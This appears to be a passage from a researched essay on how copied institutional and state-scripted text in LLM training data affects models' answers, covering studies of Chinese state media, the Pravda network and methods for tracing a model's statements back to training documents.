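Those results are for equal numbers of true and false solutions, but Krestnikov also varied the proportions, using the smallest model. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons. At 80 per cent, it did so in 90 per cent. Comparing single pairs is fair here because one rule allows only one wrong solution per problem. Random errors had less effect. With four different wrong solutions for each correct one, the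 correct solution still held 36.1 per cent in the model with 86 million parameters, compared with the 20 per cent expected from frequency alone.

Faithful copies of one wrong statement are more like the false rule than the random errors. If thirty journalists read the port report independently and most misread it, they might print 14, 38, 45 and so on, and the correct figure could still be the most common answer even if only a few got it right. But when thirty sites reprint one article with a mistake in it, they all give the same wrong figure. In the training text, that mistake looks just like a fact, and differs from the correct figure mainly in how often it appears.

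The comparison has two weak points. The experiments used a false rule to produce thousands of different texts, so they varied the share of false texts, not the number of identical copies. A model can also learn a rule of algebra from many examples, but it can't work out an accident figure from other training data. The problem may therefore be worse for institutional facts, because even a strong model can't check such a figure by reasoning.

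Consistency also wasn't always enough for a false rule to beat the correct one. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, and the correct share was still 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Errors seem to do better when a model can predict them. In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which of ten errors appeared, a pattern that models could partly learn. The correct share fell to between 43 and 45 per cent in the larger models, although the correct solution still had more probability than the particular error in the training data.

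In one test on ordinary prose, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text assigned a higher probability to the true version in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, so they did not filter out the consistent falsehood here either. These models had at most 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The experiments also did not ask each question in several ways. They measured probabilities, which are related to belief but are not a full test of it.

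The first half of premise 3, that models learn frequent text better, is therefore well supported. Direct evidence for the second half, that they believe it more strongly, comes only from small models and mostly from mathematics. Commercial models have far more text to compare and go through later training that rewards correct answers, and either difference could weaken the effect.

The news items also leave out the port report's caveat without denying it, and this omission is the main problem. A model may omit the caveat simply because it hasn't learned it, without having to choose between two claims. The findings on rare facts are a better guide to that risk than Krestnikov's.

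### Copies and independent evidence

A model can reasonably trust a claim more if many sources have confirmed it independently. Reprints don't add independent confirmation, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a source that investigates crane accidents has a 0.8 probability of reporting a decline if accidents really declined, and a 0.2 probability if they didn't. A reader with no prior opinion starts with odds of 1 to 1 that accidents declined.

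1. One report of a fall multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes the probability 80 per cent.
2. Three sources that investigated separately and agree multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes it 98.5 per cent.
3. A site that reprints whatever the original source published would report a fall whether or not there was one. It multiplies the odds by 1, so after thirty reprints the probability is still 80 per cent.

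Ordinary pretraining doesn't distinguish independent reports from copies. It adjusts the model on every text that remains after data cleaning, whether the author checked the facts firsthand or copied a press release. Copies can therefore increase a claim's influence on the model even though they provide no new evidence.

The main objection is that people don't copy at random. Editors choose stories they think matter, and users upload documents they find useful. Fang and colleagues' results support choosing documents by their number of copies, but not training on all the copies.

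A claim may be important enough to reprint because it is startling, but that doesn't make it accurate. Whether a reprint counts as evidence depends on what the editor did before publishing it. An editor who rang the port operators and asked for their accident records has partly repeated the investigation, so that article should count as additional evidence, whereas a site that publishes agency stories automatically has checked nothing. The two articles can be identical, so neither deduplication software nor a model could tell from the text which one had been checked.

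If thirty sites reprint an agency's statement that crane accidents fell by 40 per cent, the reprints are good evidence that the agency published that figure. If one site had invented the quotation, the others would probably not have it unless they had copied from that site. For some questions about institutions, such as whether a ministry announced a new rule, users mostly want to know what was published. But the reprints don't help establish whether accidents fell by 40 per cent. For that, a reader would want separate evidence, such as an insurer's count of crane claims.

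### Testing this on institutional documents

None of these studies varied the number of copies of an institution's document and then measured what a model believed about the institution. Experiments that train finished models further on state news come closer. Chang and colleagues used text about a fictional institution, the government of Mars, but they tested whether models learned the text and didn't set it against other accounts.

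The methods for such an experiment already exist. *Hubble* (2025) describes models pretrained on web text into which the researchers had inserted chosen passages up to 256 times each. They first removed matching documents from the rest of the data, so they knew exactly how many copies each model was trained on. The insertions didn't reduce the models' general abilities. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar design with 3-billion-parameter models and book excerpts that appear between 1 and 128 times.

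A researcher could replace those passages with reports from invented agencies. One model would train on a single complete report, and three others would train on the report plus thirty reprints of its summary, thirty rewordings, and thirty accounts written as separate investigations, respectively. The researcher would then ask each model, in several phrasings, what the agency found and which ports the finding covers. The models would answer from memory, because repetition inside a prompt is a separate effect. If reprints and separate investigations produced equally firm answers, that would be direct evidence that a model treats copies as confirmation.

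## State-scripted text that circulates without its source

A government can arrange for its own text to be copied. In China, dozens of newspapers may print the same official script on one day, and parts of it then appear on websites unrelated to government or news. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in open training data and for its effects on commercial models' answers. Their six studies, published in Nature in May 2026, are the fullest evidence so far that copied institutional text affects what models say about institutions. The studies concern state media, not policy reports, and the researchers changed a model's training data in only one of them.

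### State text in an open dataset

The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends Chinese newspapers scripts to print. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied about ten million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 and identified 530,694 that were probably based on scripts from the department or another central body. For the new study, the team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought and shows them approved content from official sources. They call the combined collection "state-coordinated media". The app discloses where its content comes from, but scripted articles appear as the newspapers' own reports, so their issuer is hidden from the start.

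In the first study, the team searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. It contains 189.5 million documents, and its makers had already removed duplicates. The team compared runs of five words, as deduplication software does, but used cosine similarity instead of Jaccard similarity. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the formula is

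similarity = shared runs / √(runs in A × runs in B)

They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match, which is low enough to find an article inside a much longer page. If an article of 400 runs appears whole on a page of 10,000, the cosine similarity is 400/2,000, or 0.2. The Jaccard similarity is only 0.04, so deduplication at FineWeb's settings would almost never match the two. Two research assistants checked the threshold by reading a sample of pairs. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6 per cent involved copying, either of one text by the other or of a shared source by both. The other assistant put the figure at 94.8 per cent.

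Just over 3.1 million training documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, shared substantial wording with state-coordinated media. The rate was close to that average for pages about football or the weather, but ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent for pages that mention political leaders and institutions. The highest rate was for pages that mention plenums of the party's Central Committee, according to the project's web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

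Waight and colleagues point out that the 3.1 million documents containing state-coordinated text are about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison overstates the gap, since it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. The team also made a fairer comparison by searching for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way. They found matches in 0.13 per cent of the dataset, so state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common.

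The 3.1 million matching documents are best understood as pages that contain some of the state's wording, since most are not full reprints. Many combine several items, only one of which overlaps with a state article. Others share set phrases, such as the official name of a doctrine, which a writer can pick up without copying an article. The team thinks this spread of standard wording probably accounts for more of the matches than newspapers printing scripts do.

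### Addresses that do not show the issuer

Only 12.2 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news address. The team searched the addresses for the Chinese government's domain and the domains of 3,383 Chinese news websites. State wording was still more common on these sites than elsewhere, since they supplied only 7.64 per cent of all the Chinese documents.

The ten sites with the most matches include a party-owned news site in Beijing, the Xinhua news agency and the central government's website. They also include the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Even the top site supplied only 4,059 documents, or 0.13 per cent of the matches.

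The web address is usually the only record of a document's source that a dataset keeps, and for most of the matching documents it does not show that the state wrote any of the text. A developer who wanted to limit the influence of state media might delete every page from known government and news sites. On these figures, that would remove about 8 per cent of the Chinese text but leave 88 per cent of the matching documents. Putting the address in front of each document during training would have the same problem, because the model would learn to associate the state's wording with the site that republished it, such as a machine manufacturer's.

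The figure could be too low or too high. The list of sites is incomplete, so the true share from government and news sites is probably higher, although searching for domain names in full addresses also produces some false matches. A commercial newspaper's address counts as a known source here, even though it doesn't show that the article was scripted. The text itself can also identify the issuer. Many Chinese news articles open with a line such as "Xinhua, Beijing, 10 May", and a copy can keep that line wherever it is posted. The team did not count how many of the matching pages still named a state source in their text.

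### Recitation by commercial models

Commercial training data is not public, so the second study used recitation as indirect evidence of what the best-known models were trained on. The team picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced the rest, allowing for small differences. They did the same with common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

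The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the common web phrases. The formulaic style of official language does not seem to explain this, because the state phrases should have been harder to predict from their openings. When the team looked up each opening in a sample of 9.5 million web documents, only 6 per cent of the state openings had a single continuation, compared with 44 per cent of the others.

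Set phrases could still have reached the models through pages that never contained a state article. So the team also tested three-sentence passages, chosen at random from 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced 37 different passages in total, and Claude 3 Opus alone reproduced 26. That is a very low rate, but reproducing passages of this length is good evidence that whole articles were in the training data.

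Some of the text the models reproduced is ordinary official information. One passage reports that China's central bank cut its one-year lending rate to 5.1 per cent and its deposit rate to 2.25 per cent in May 2015. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus completed it with the right figures. GPT-4 then added that this was the third cut since 2015, but according to the article it was the second that year. The article opens with a Xinhua dateline, so this copy kept a mark of its source.

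### Further training on scripted news

Text in the training data need not change a model's answers, so in the third study the team trained a model on scripted news and measured the difference. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three collections:

- scripted newspaper articles
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length
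- Chinese web pages from CulturaX with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media, matched by length

The team trained each version on up to 64,000 examples and then on the same set of mostly English instructions, so that it could answer questions. They then asked every version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China's government.

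The new model, trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news, gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on any of the three collections made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. The differences could be large, as they were when the question was whether China is an autocracy.

| Further training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
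| Other Chinese web pages | Yes, an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country |

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, whose writing shares some characters with Chinese. English answers also changed somewhat. The team found similar results with the newer Llama 3.1. The effect shrank when they translated the instructions into Chinese, which suggests that training after pretraining can partly offset what a model learned from state text.

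One of Nature's reviewers found the result unsurprising because the model was small and trained almost entirely on state text, whereas a commercial model's training data also includes neutral and critical writing. The team accepted that no outsider can reproduce commercial training. They added that their model was trained on the scripted articles near the end, when text tends to have more influence. Both differences make the 80 per cent figure a poor guide to the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude. They affect the comparison between the three collections less, because the model was trained on each equally late and in equal amounts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that scripted text influences a model more than other news from the same press.

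The experiment shows that the content and wording of state text can change a model's answers, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of copying. The team removed duplicates from the articles before training, although differing reprints of some scripts remained. They did not vary how many copies of a script the model read or whether the articles named the state as their source, so the experiment does not show how much repetition adds or whether naming the source would have reduced the effect.

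### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese state text has influenced commercial models, its effect should be larger in Chinese than in English, as it was in Llama 2. In the fourth study, the team asked models the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that judges saw each pair in one language and could not tell which answer came from the Chinese question.

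In a preregistered test, nine research assistants compared answers from GPT-3.5 and rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time when the question was about China. On other questions they did so 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When a language model judged answers to a larger set of questions, the rates for China were 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. The rate was higher for the larger model in both families. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when the question was in Chinese.

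The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real users. The team used 822 prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model they tested was again more favourable in Chinese.

The experiments in these two studies show that asking a question in Chinese changes the answer, but they don't show which training documents are responsible. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China on average, even without a state script, and a model would learn that too. The team names this as the main difficulty in interpreting the result.

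### A comparison of 37 countries

The last study extends the comparison to countries with very different media. The team chose 37 that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, so that the country's own press is likely to dominate the text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the national language and in English. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

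In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern could have come from the English answers, for instance if English-language writing is especially critical of unfree governments. To test this, the team repeated part of the study with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese. It also held with other measures of media freedom, but was much weaker for questions about individual leaders.

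The main results for both audits come from models that are now old. On their project website, Waight and colleagues use the newest models available when the paper came out to replicate the recitation test, the Chinese and English audit, and the 37-country comparison.

### How far the inference holds

Waight and colleagues find state-scripted text in open datasets, demonstrate that such text can change a model, and report a consistent pattern in commercial models. Only the Llama experiment shows that training text causes changes in a model's answers. The first two studies measure what is in the data, and the comparison of countries is a correlation. They acknowledge these limits and accept that each result has other, possibly harmless, explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together.

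That is a reasonable conclusion about state control, which includes more than copying. A government that controls the press also removes criticism, and a model trained on what remains would be more favourable to that government even if nobody had copied a script. The team treats censorship as part of the same influence. The difference matters for the argument about copies because the audits of commercial models cannot separate the effects of copying from those of censorship.

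The team expects an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a large share of the text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little training text and few speakers elsewhere. An ordinary agency that publishes in English meets few of these conditions. The port agency's summary sentence is consistent because thirty news items repeat it, but the agency doesn't control what else people write about crane safety. The studies also measured how favourable answers were to a government, not whether they correctly reported its findings or rules.

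A smaller test in the paper's supplement used official childhood vaccination schedules, which are closer to ordinary policy documents. The schedules came from 59 countries and contained 1,128 recommendations about when to give a particular dose. The team asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose. Every model most often gave the age recommended in the United States. Even where the country's own recommendation was different, the models gave the American one between 50.8 and 68.8 per cent of the time.

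GPT-4o did somewhat better for countries whose language is spoken almost nowhere else. Where a country's recommended age differs from the American one, the team estimates that GPT-4o gave the country's own age 8 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the language's speakers live there, and 16.8 per cent of the time if 98 per cent do. A Croatian parent who asks in Croatian probably wants the Croatian schedule, but the questions did not name a country, so an American answer is not a false statement about Croatia's health ministry. The result fits the view that models repeat the advice of the institution with the most text rather than the one with authority over the matter where the person asking lives, although the team didn't count how often each schedule appears in training data.

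### The Pravda network

The dispute over Russia's Pravda network also centers on the difficulty of telling copied text from missing text. The network's roughly 150 websites, which are unconnected with the newspaper Pravda, republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages. Like the scripted Chinese articles, this material reaches readers through websites that do not belong to its issuer.

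In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard took this as a sign that the network had gotten Russian propaganda into Western AI systems by publishing it in bulk.

Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much smaller problem in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8 per cent, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. The researchers attributed the references to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that chatbots turn up the network's pages instead.

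The two rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as a person trying to produce disinformation might. The last two were likely to draw out false answers, so the headline rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see one. The lower rate is probably a better guide, though it comes from fewer chatbots and different questions.

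The explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Thirty copies of a false claim matter most when nobody has published a correction, and a network that posts in bulk on obscure subjects will fill many such gaps whether or not it intends to influence AI. But the explanations lead to different remedies. If the problem is the number of copies, developers need to find and remove them, whereas an institution can help with a lack of other sources by publishing its own clear account in the languages people use to ask about it.

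Neither audit can show how much of this happens in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and when one links to a Pravda page, it probably found that page in a search. The underlying model may not have learned the false claim at all.

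## Tracing a model's statement back to documents

When a chatbot answers without searching the web, it gives no link to a source. Anyone who wants to know where a statement came from has to trace it back to the model's training text. Training data attribution methods try to identify which documents would have changed the output if the developer had left them out and retrained the model.

Finding documents that contain a model's statement is a different task from finding the documents that led the model to produce it. Suppose a model generates the claim that new inspection rules cut crane accidents by 40 per cent. Thirty news items in its training data may give that figure, yet the model might have generated the same claim if any one of them had been left out. The claim may also depend on text that doesn't mention the figure.

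### Text matching

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and everything the model trained on, which for one OLMo model means 3.2 billion documents. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, it keeps 23.
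3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight.

The search takes about four and a half seconds. The team has sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For most web documents, the user can also see the original address. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither proof that the document caused the output nor evidence that the statement is true.

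If the port agency's report and all thirty news items are in the training data, 31 documents contain the summary sentence. The tool shows ten of them, so there is about a one in three chance that the agency's report is among them. If deduplication removed all but one copy, a trace can find only that copy, which may not be the agency's. *K2-V2*, for example, describes a process for choosing between near-duplicates that preferred curated collections to Common Crawl and newer documents to older ones.

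Exact matching fails when a model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the matches into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. An answer that reworded a source to say crane accidents "fell by two-fifths" would cause the same problem.

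### Influence estimation

The direct way to test a document's effect is to train the model again without it. This takes a lot of computation even on a tiny scale. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of a small model to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024, because results vary by chance and each comparison had to be repeated.

Influence estimation replaces retraining with a calculation on the finished model:

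1. Compute the gradient for the answer, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the answer's probability.
2. Compute the same for each training document.
3. Correct for curvature, which describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction.
4. Multiply the two gradients parameter by parameter and add up the results. A high score means that training on the document pushes the model towards the answer, so removing it should make the answer less likely.

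In symbols, the influence of document d on answer q is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where L is the model's error on a text, ∇L is its gradient and H is the matrix of curvatures. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied their version, TrackStar, to a whole pretraining dataset. They trained a model of that size on C4, divided the dataset into 365 million passages, and compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. The resulting index took up 87 terabytes.

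They then traced 5,415 simple facts and compared TrackStar with two search methods. To check a retrieved passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
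| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (estimated influence) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that change the model's predictions. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the model's probability for it by only 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar chose. This check adds a passage at the end of training, so it is only indirect evidence of what removing the passage would have done.

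### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Some of TrackStar's top results look odd. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, and the model may have guessed the city from the first name. Other results were probably errors, such as a podcast announcement about comics that ranked first for the statement that Cadillac was founded in Detroit. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models got larger and were trained for longer.

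In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check whether influence methods find the right text. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, or only one part, unless that name was very common. The first model got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and the second got 261 of those wrong. The second model still got the other 400 or so right, perhaps because it could guess them from related text or because the filter had missed some sentences.

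Retraining had confirmed that the deleted sentences mattered for the 261 lost facts. Yet when one of the better influence methods ranked sentences for each fact, only 19 per cent of its top ten named both parts of the fact, while 66 per cent named just one. Some of these top-ranked sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the method overrates because they are short.

These models were small, but doubts about the method extend to larger ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that the top-ranked documents are the sources of a model's statement.

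### A test on invented articles

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) set the more modest task of finding the document that best supports an answer. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about made-up people, places and things, and trained nine open models further on them. They asked the models questions about the articles and tested whether various methods could rank the right article, or a paraphrase of it, among the top ten.

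The benchmark also contains "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, style and much of its wording but omit or alter the facts needed to answer the question. The truncated re-upload of the port report is a natural anti-document for any question about the caveat.

| Type of question | Best of eleven search methods | Ranking program trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
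| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average of all five types | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The comparison favors the search methods, because the team picked the best one separately for each model and type of question. But the ranking program learned from thousands of answers whose sources were known, and nobody has such a list for a real pretraining dataset. It also chose from only a few thousand articles and their variants, rather than billions of documents. Even so, it missed the source of more than four in five answers to indirect questions. Li and colleagues add that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer.

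### Why copies defeat the removal test

Suppose that each copy of a claim has a 0.2 probability of teaching it to a model, independently of the others. With n copies, the model learns the claim with probability

1 − 0.8ⁿ

The table shows what happens when a developer removes one copy or all of them.

| Copies | Chance that the model learns the claim | Drop after removing one copy | Drop after removing all |
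|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |
| 5 | 67.2% | 8.2 points | 67.2 points |
| 10 | 89.3% | 2.7 points | 89.3 points |
| 20 | 98.8% | 0.3 points | 98.8 points |

A developer who tested twenty copies one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although the model could not have learned the claim without them. Adding up the twenty separate effects doesn't solve the problem, because they total only 5.8 points.

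If the port agency's own report is one of the twenty texts, removing it also changes almost nothing, even though the journalists could not have written the other nineteen without it. The removal test measures how much a model depends on one file in its training data, which is a poor guide to where the claim originated.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect in a real model in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They took 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that each occurred once, and another 100 that each occurred as an original and four copies that each had one token of the answer changed. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of this material, and compared the models that had seen a given text with those that had not.

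A text's effect on the model's prediction of that same text averaged 1.41 if the text was unique and 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. But the models reproduced answers that had near-duplicates much more closely, scoring 0.36 for overlap with the original, compared with 0.07 for unique answers. The models therefore seemed to depend least on any single document for the texts they had learned best.

Influence estimates also get worse as more documents repeat a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. With one document per fact, the TRAK method ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. With fifty, fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents were in its top fifty. A stronger method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

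Part of the reason is that the usual gradient for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. Repetition makes a model more confident, so a much-copied claim probably leaves little gradient to trace. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of the right documents found by six methods rose by between 35 and 72 percentage points. This makes it easier to find the individual documents in a group, but it doesn't measure their combined effect.

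### Scoring copies as a group

The remedy is to treat the copies as one unit and estimate the effect of removing them all. The standard method adds up the documents' individual scores, which underestimates the effect of removing similar documents. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of documents, which is larger when the two push the model in the same direction. In tests on small models, none of them language models, the resulting estimates matched the results of retraining much better than the plain sum did.

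Measuring the effects of pairs may not be enough for heavily copied text. In the example with twenty copies, the single effects and the extra effects of all 190 pairs add up to 19.5 points, far below 98.8. A developer might have to retrain without the whole group to see its effect.

Choi, Heo and colleagues point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) that when a group's total effect is near zero, it may be because no member matters or because large effects cancel out. Deduplication software would put the port agency's draft and final report in the same group, although one pushes the model towards 25 per cent and the other towards 40. Choi and colleagues propose splitting a group into clusters with similar effects and estimating each cluster's contribution.

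All of this depends on finding the copies. If a developer finds and removes ten of the twenty, there is still an 89.3 per cent probability that the model learns the claim from the other ten, so the measured drop is only 9.5 points, about a tenth of the effect of all twenty. Software that compares wording will miss translations and most rewritten news stories. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a way to group training text by meaning instead, using patterns in a model's internal activity, but such a group may also include independent reports.

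The Open Data Institute has tried something close to group removal on real institutional text. Its researchers used "unlearning", which alters a finished model to suppress what it learned from certain material, to remove the content of gov.uk websites from several models. The models' inaccuracy rose by 42.6 per cent, and some misinformed users about their eligibility for Child Benefit. This is good evidence that the information on those sites matters to the models' accuracy, but weaker evidence that the government's own copies do, since unlearning may also suppress the same information learned from charities or news sites.

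### Models with undisclosed training data

OLMoTrace needs the full training data, and influence estimation also needs the model's parameters. The companies behind leading commercial models publish neither, so outsiders can't use these methods on those models. Recitation tests can show that a passage was probably in the training data, but not which copy of it, because a mirror contains the same words as the original.

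An institution can prepare for such tests before it publishes. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, distinguish between methods that infer a source afterwards and methods that plant a marker in the data beforehand. The port agency could put one unusually worded sentence in its PDF and a different one in its web edition. If a model later completed the web edition's sentence, that would be strong evidence that it had trained on that edition or a copy of it. If the model couldn't complete the sentence, that would be little evidence that it hadn't, because models rarely recite text that occurs only a few times.

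Questions about obscure facts similarly cannot always show whether a model trained on a document. The ODI also asked models 195 questions about statistics from data.gov.uk, the British government's data portal, and concluded that the models lacked knowledge of the datasets. They may never have trained on those files, or they may have trained on them without learning the figures. Some researchers train models to name their own sources, but only the developer of a commercial model can train it this way.

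An agency could count copies of its report in open datasets and use the count to guess roughly how common the report is in closed ones, since Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that are rare in one large dataset are usually rare in others. The count would not show which documents a commercial model's answer depends on. Only the developer could test that, by retraining the model without the report, the news items or both.

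## Whether models can learn where a text came from

Tracing a statement to its source would be much easier if the model had learned where its training text came from. Such a model might also treat the port agency's annex differently from a news item, which would count against premise 4. But most developers give the model only the text, without its provenance.

A model could learn about a text's origin in several senses. It might infer the origin from the text's style, as readers do with press releases. It might use a stated origin, for example by answering differently when a prompt names a government website. Or it might identify the document from which it learned a fact. These abilities are separate, so a model that recognises official prose may still be unable to identify the report a figure comes from.

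### Guessing the origin from style

Text carries traces of its origin that software can detect. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, a 2024 paper, describes classifiers that learned to match passages to seven open web datasets, including C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. All seven consist of ordinary web text, but differences in how their makers filtered it were enough to tell them apart. The classifiers could also identify which dataset a model had been trained on from the model's output.

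In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) looked for similar traces inside language models. They ran Guardian articles by 13 authors through models with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the author from a model's internal activity. The probe identified every author in the test correctly when it used activity from the model's later layers. This shows that information about the author is present while the model processes an article, but not that the model would use it when answering a question.

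Unlike a web address, a document's style stays the same when somebody reposts it, so the port report reads like the agency's work on any site. But the draft and the final report have the same style, so style can't show which is current. A machine translation may lose the style altogether.

### Training with the address attached

Trained models already respond to some extent when a prompt names a source. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that models quoted more from a body of text when the prompt asked them to rely on it, and less when the prompt named a different one.

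Metadata conditioning tries to strengthen this link by placing facts about a document, such as its web address, in front of it during training. The best-known version is MeCo (short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown"), which Gao and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. For the first 90 per cent of training, each document begins with the domain name of its site, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
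2. The model reads the domain name, but training corrects only its predictions of the document. It never practises predicting the domain name.
3. For the last 10 per cent, the documents have no domain names, so that the model also learns to work without them.

The last stage is necessary because most prompts don't begin with an address. Without it, the average score on ten benchmarks fell to 50.3, compared with 55.7 for a model trained normally.

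With all three steps, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. A normally trained model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so adding domain names cut the training text needed by a third. The method also helped models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and worked on three web datasets. Scores rose by 5.2 points on one set of science questions but fell by 1.6 on questions about social situations. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

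Adding a web address to the prompt also changed the finished model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The team also invented addresses to suit each benchmark, such as "factquizmaster.com", and these raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2.

To find out what the model gained from the domain names, the team replaced them with other labels.

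| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending of the domain name, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |
| Random string, the same for all documents from a site | 56.7 |
| Short topic description written by another model | 56.6 |

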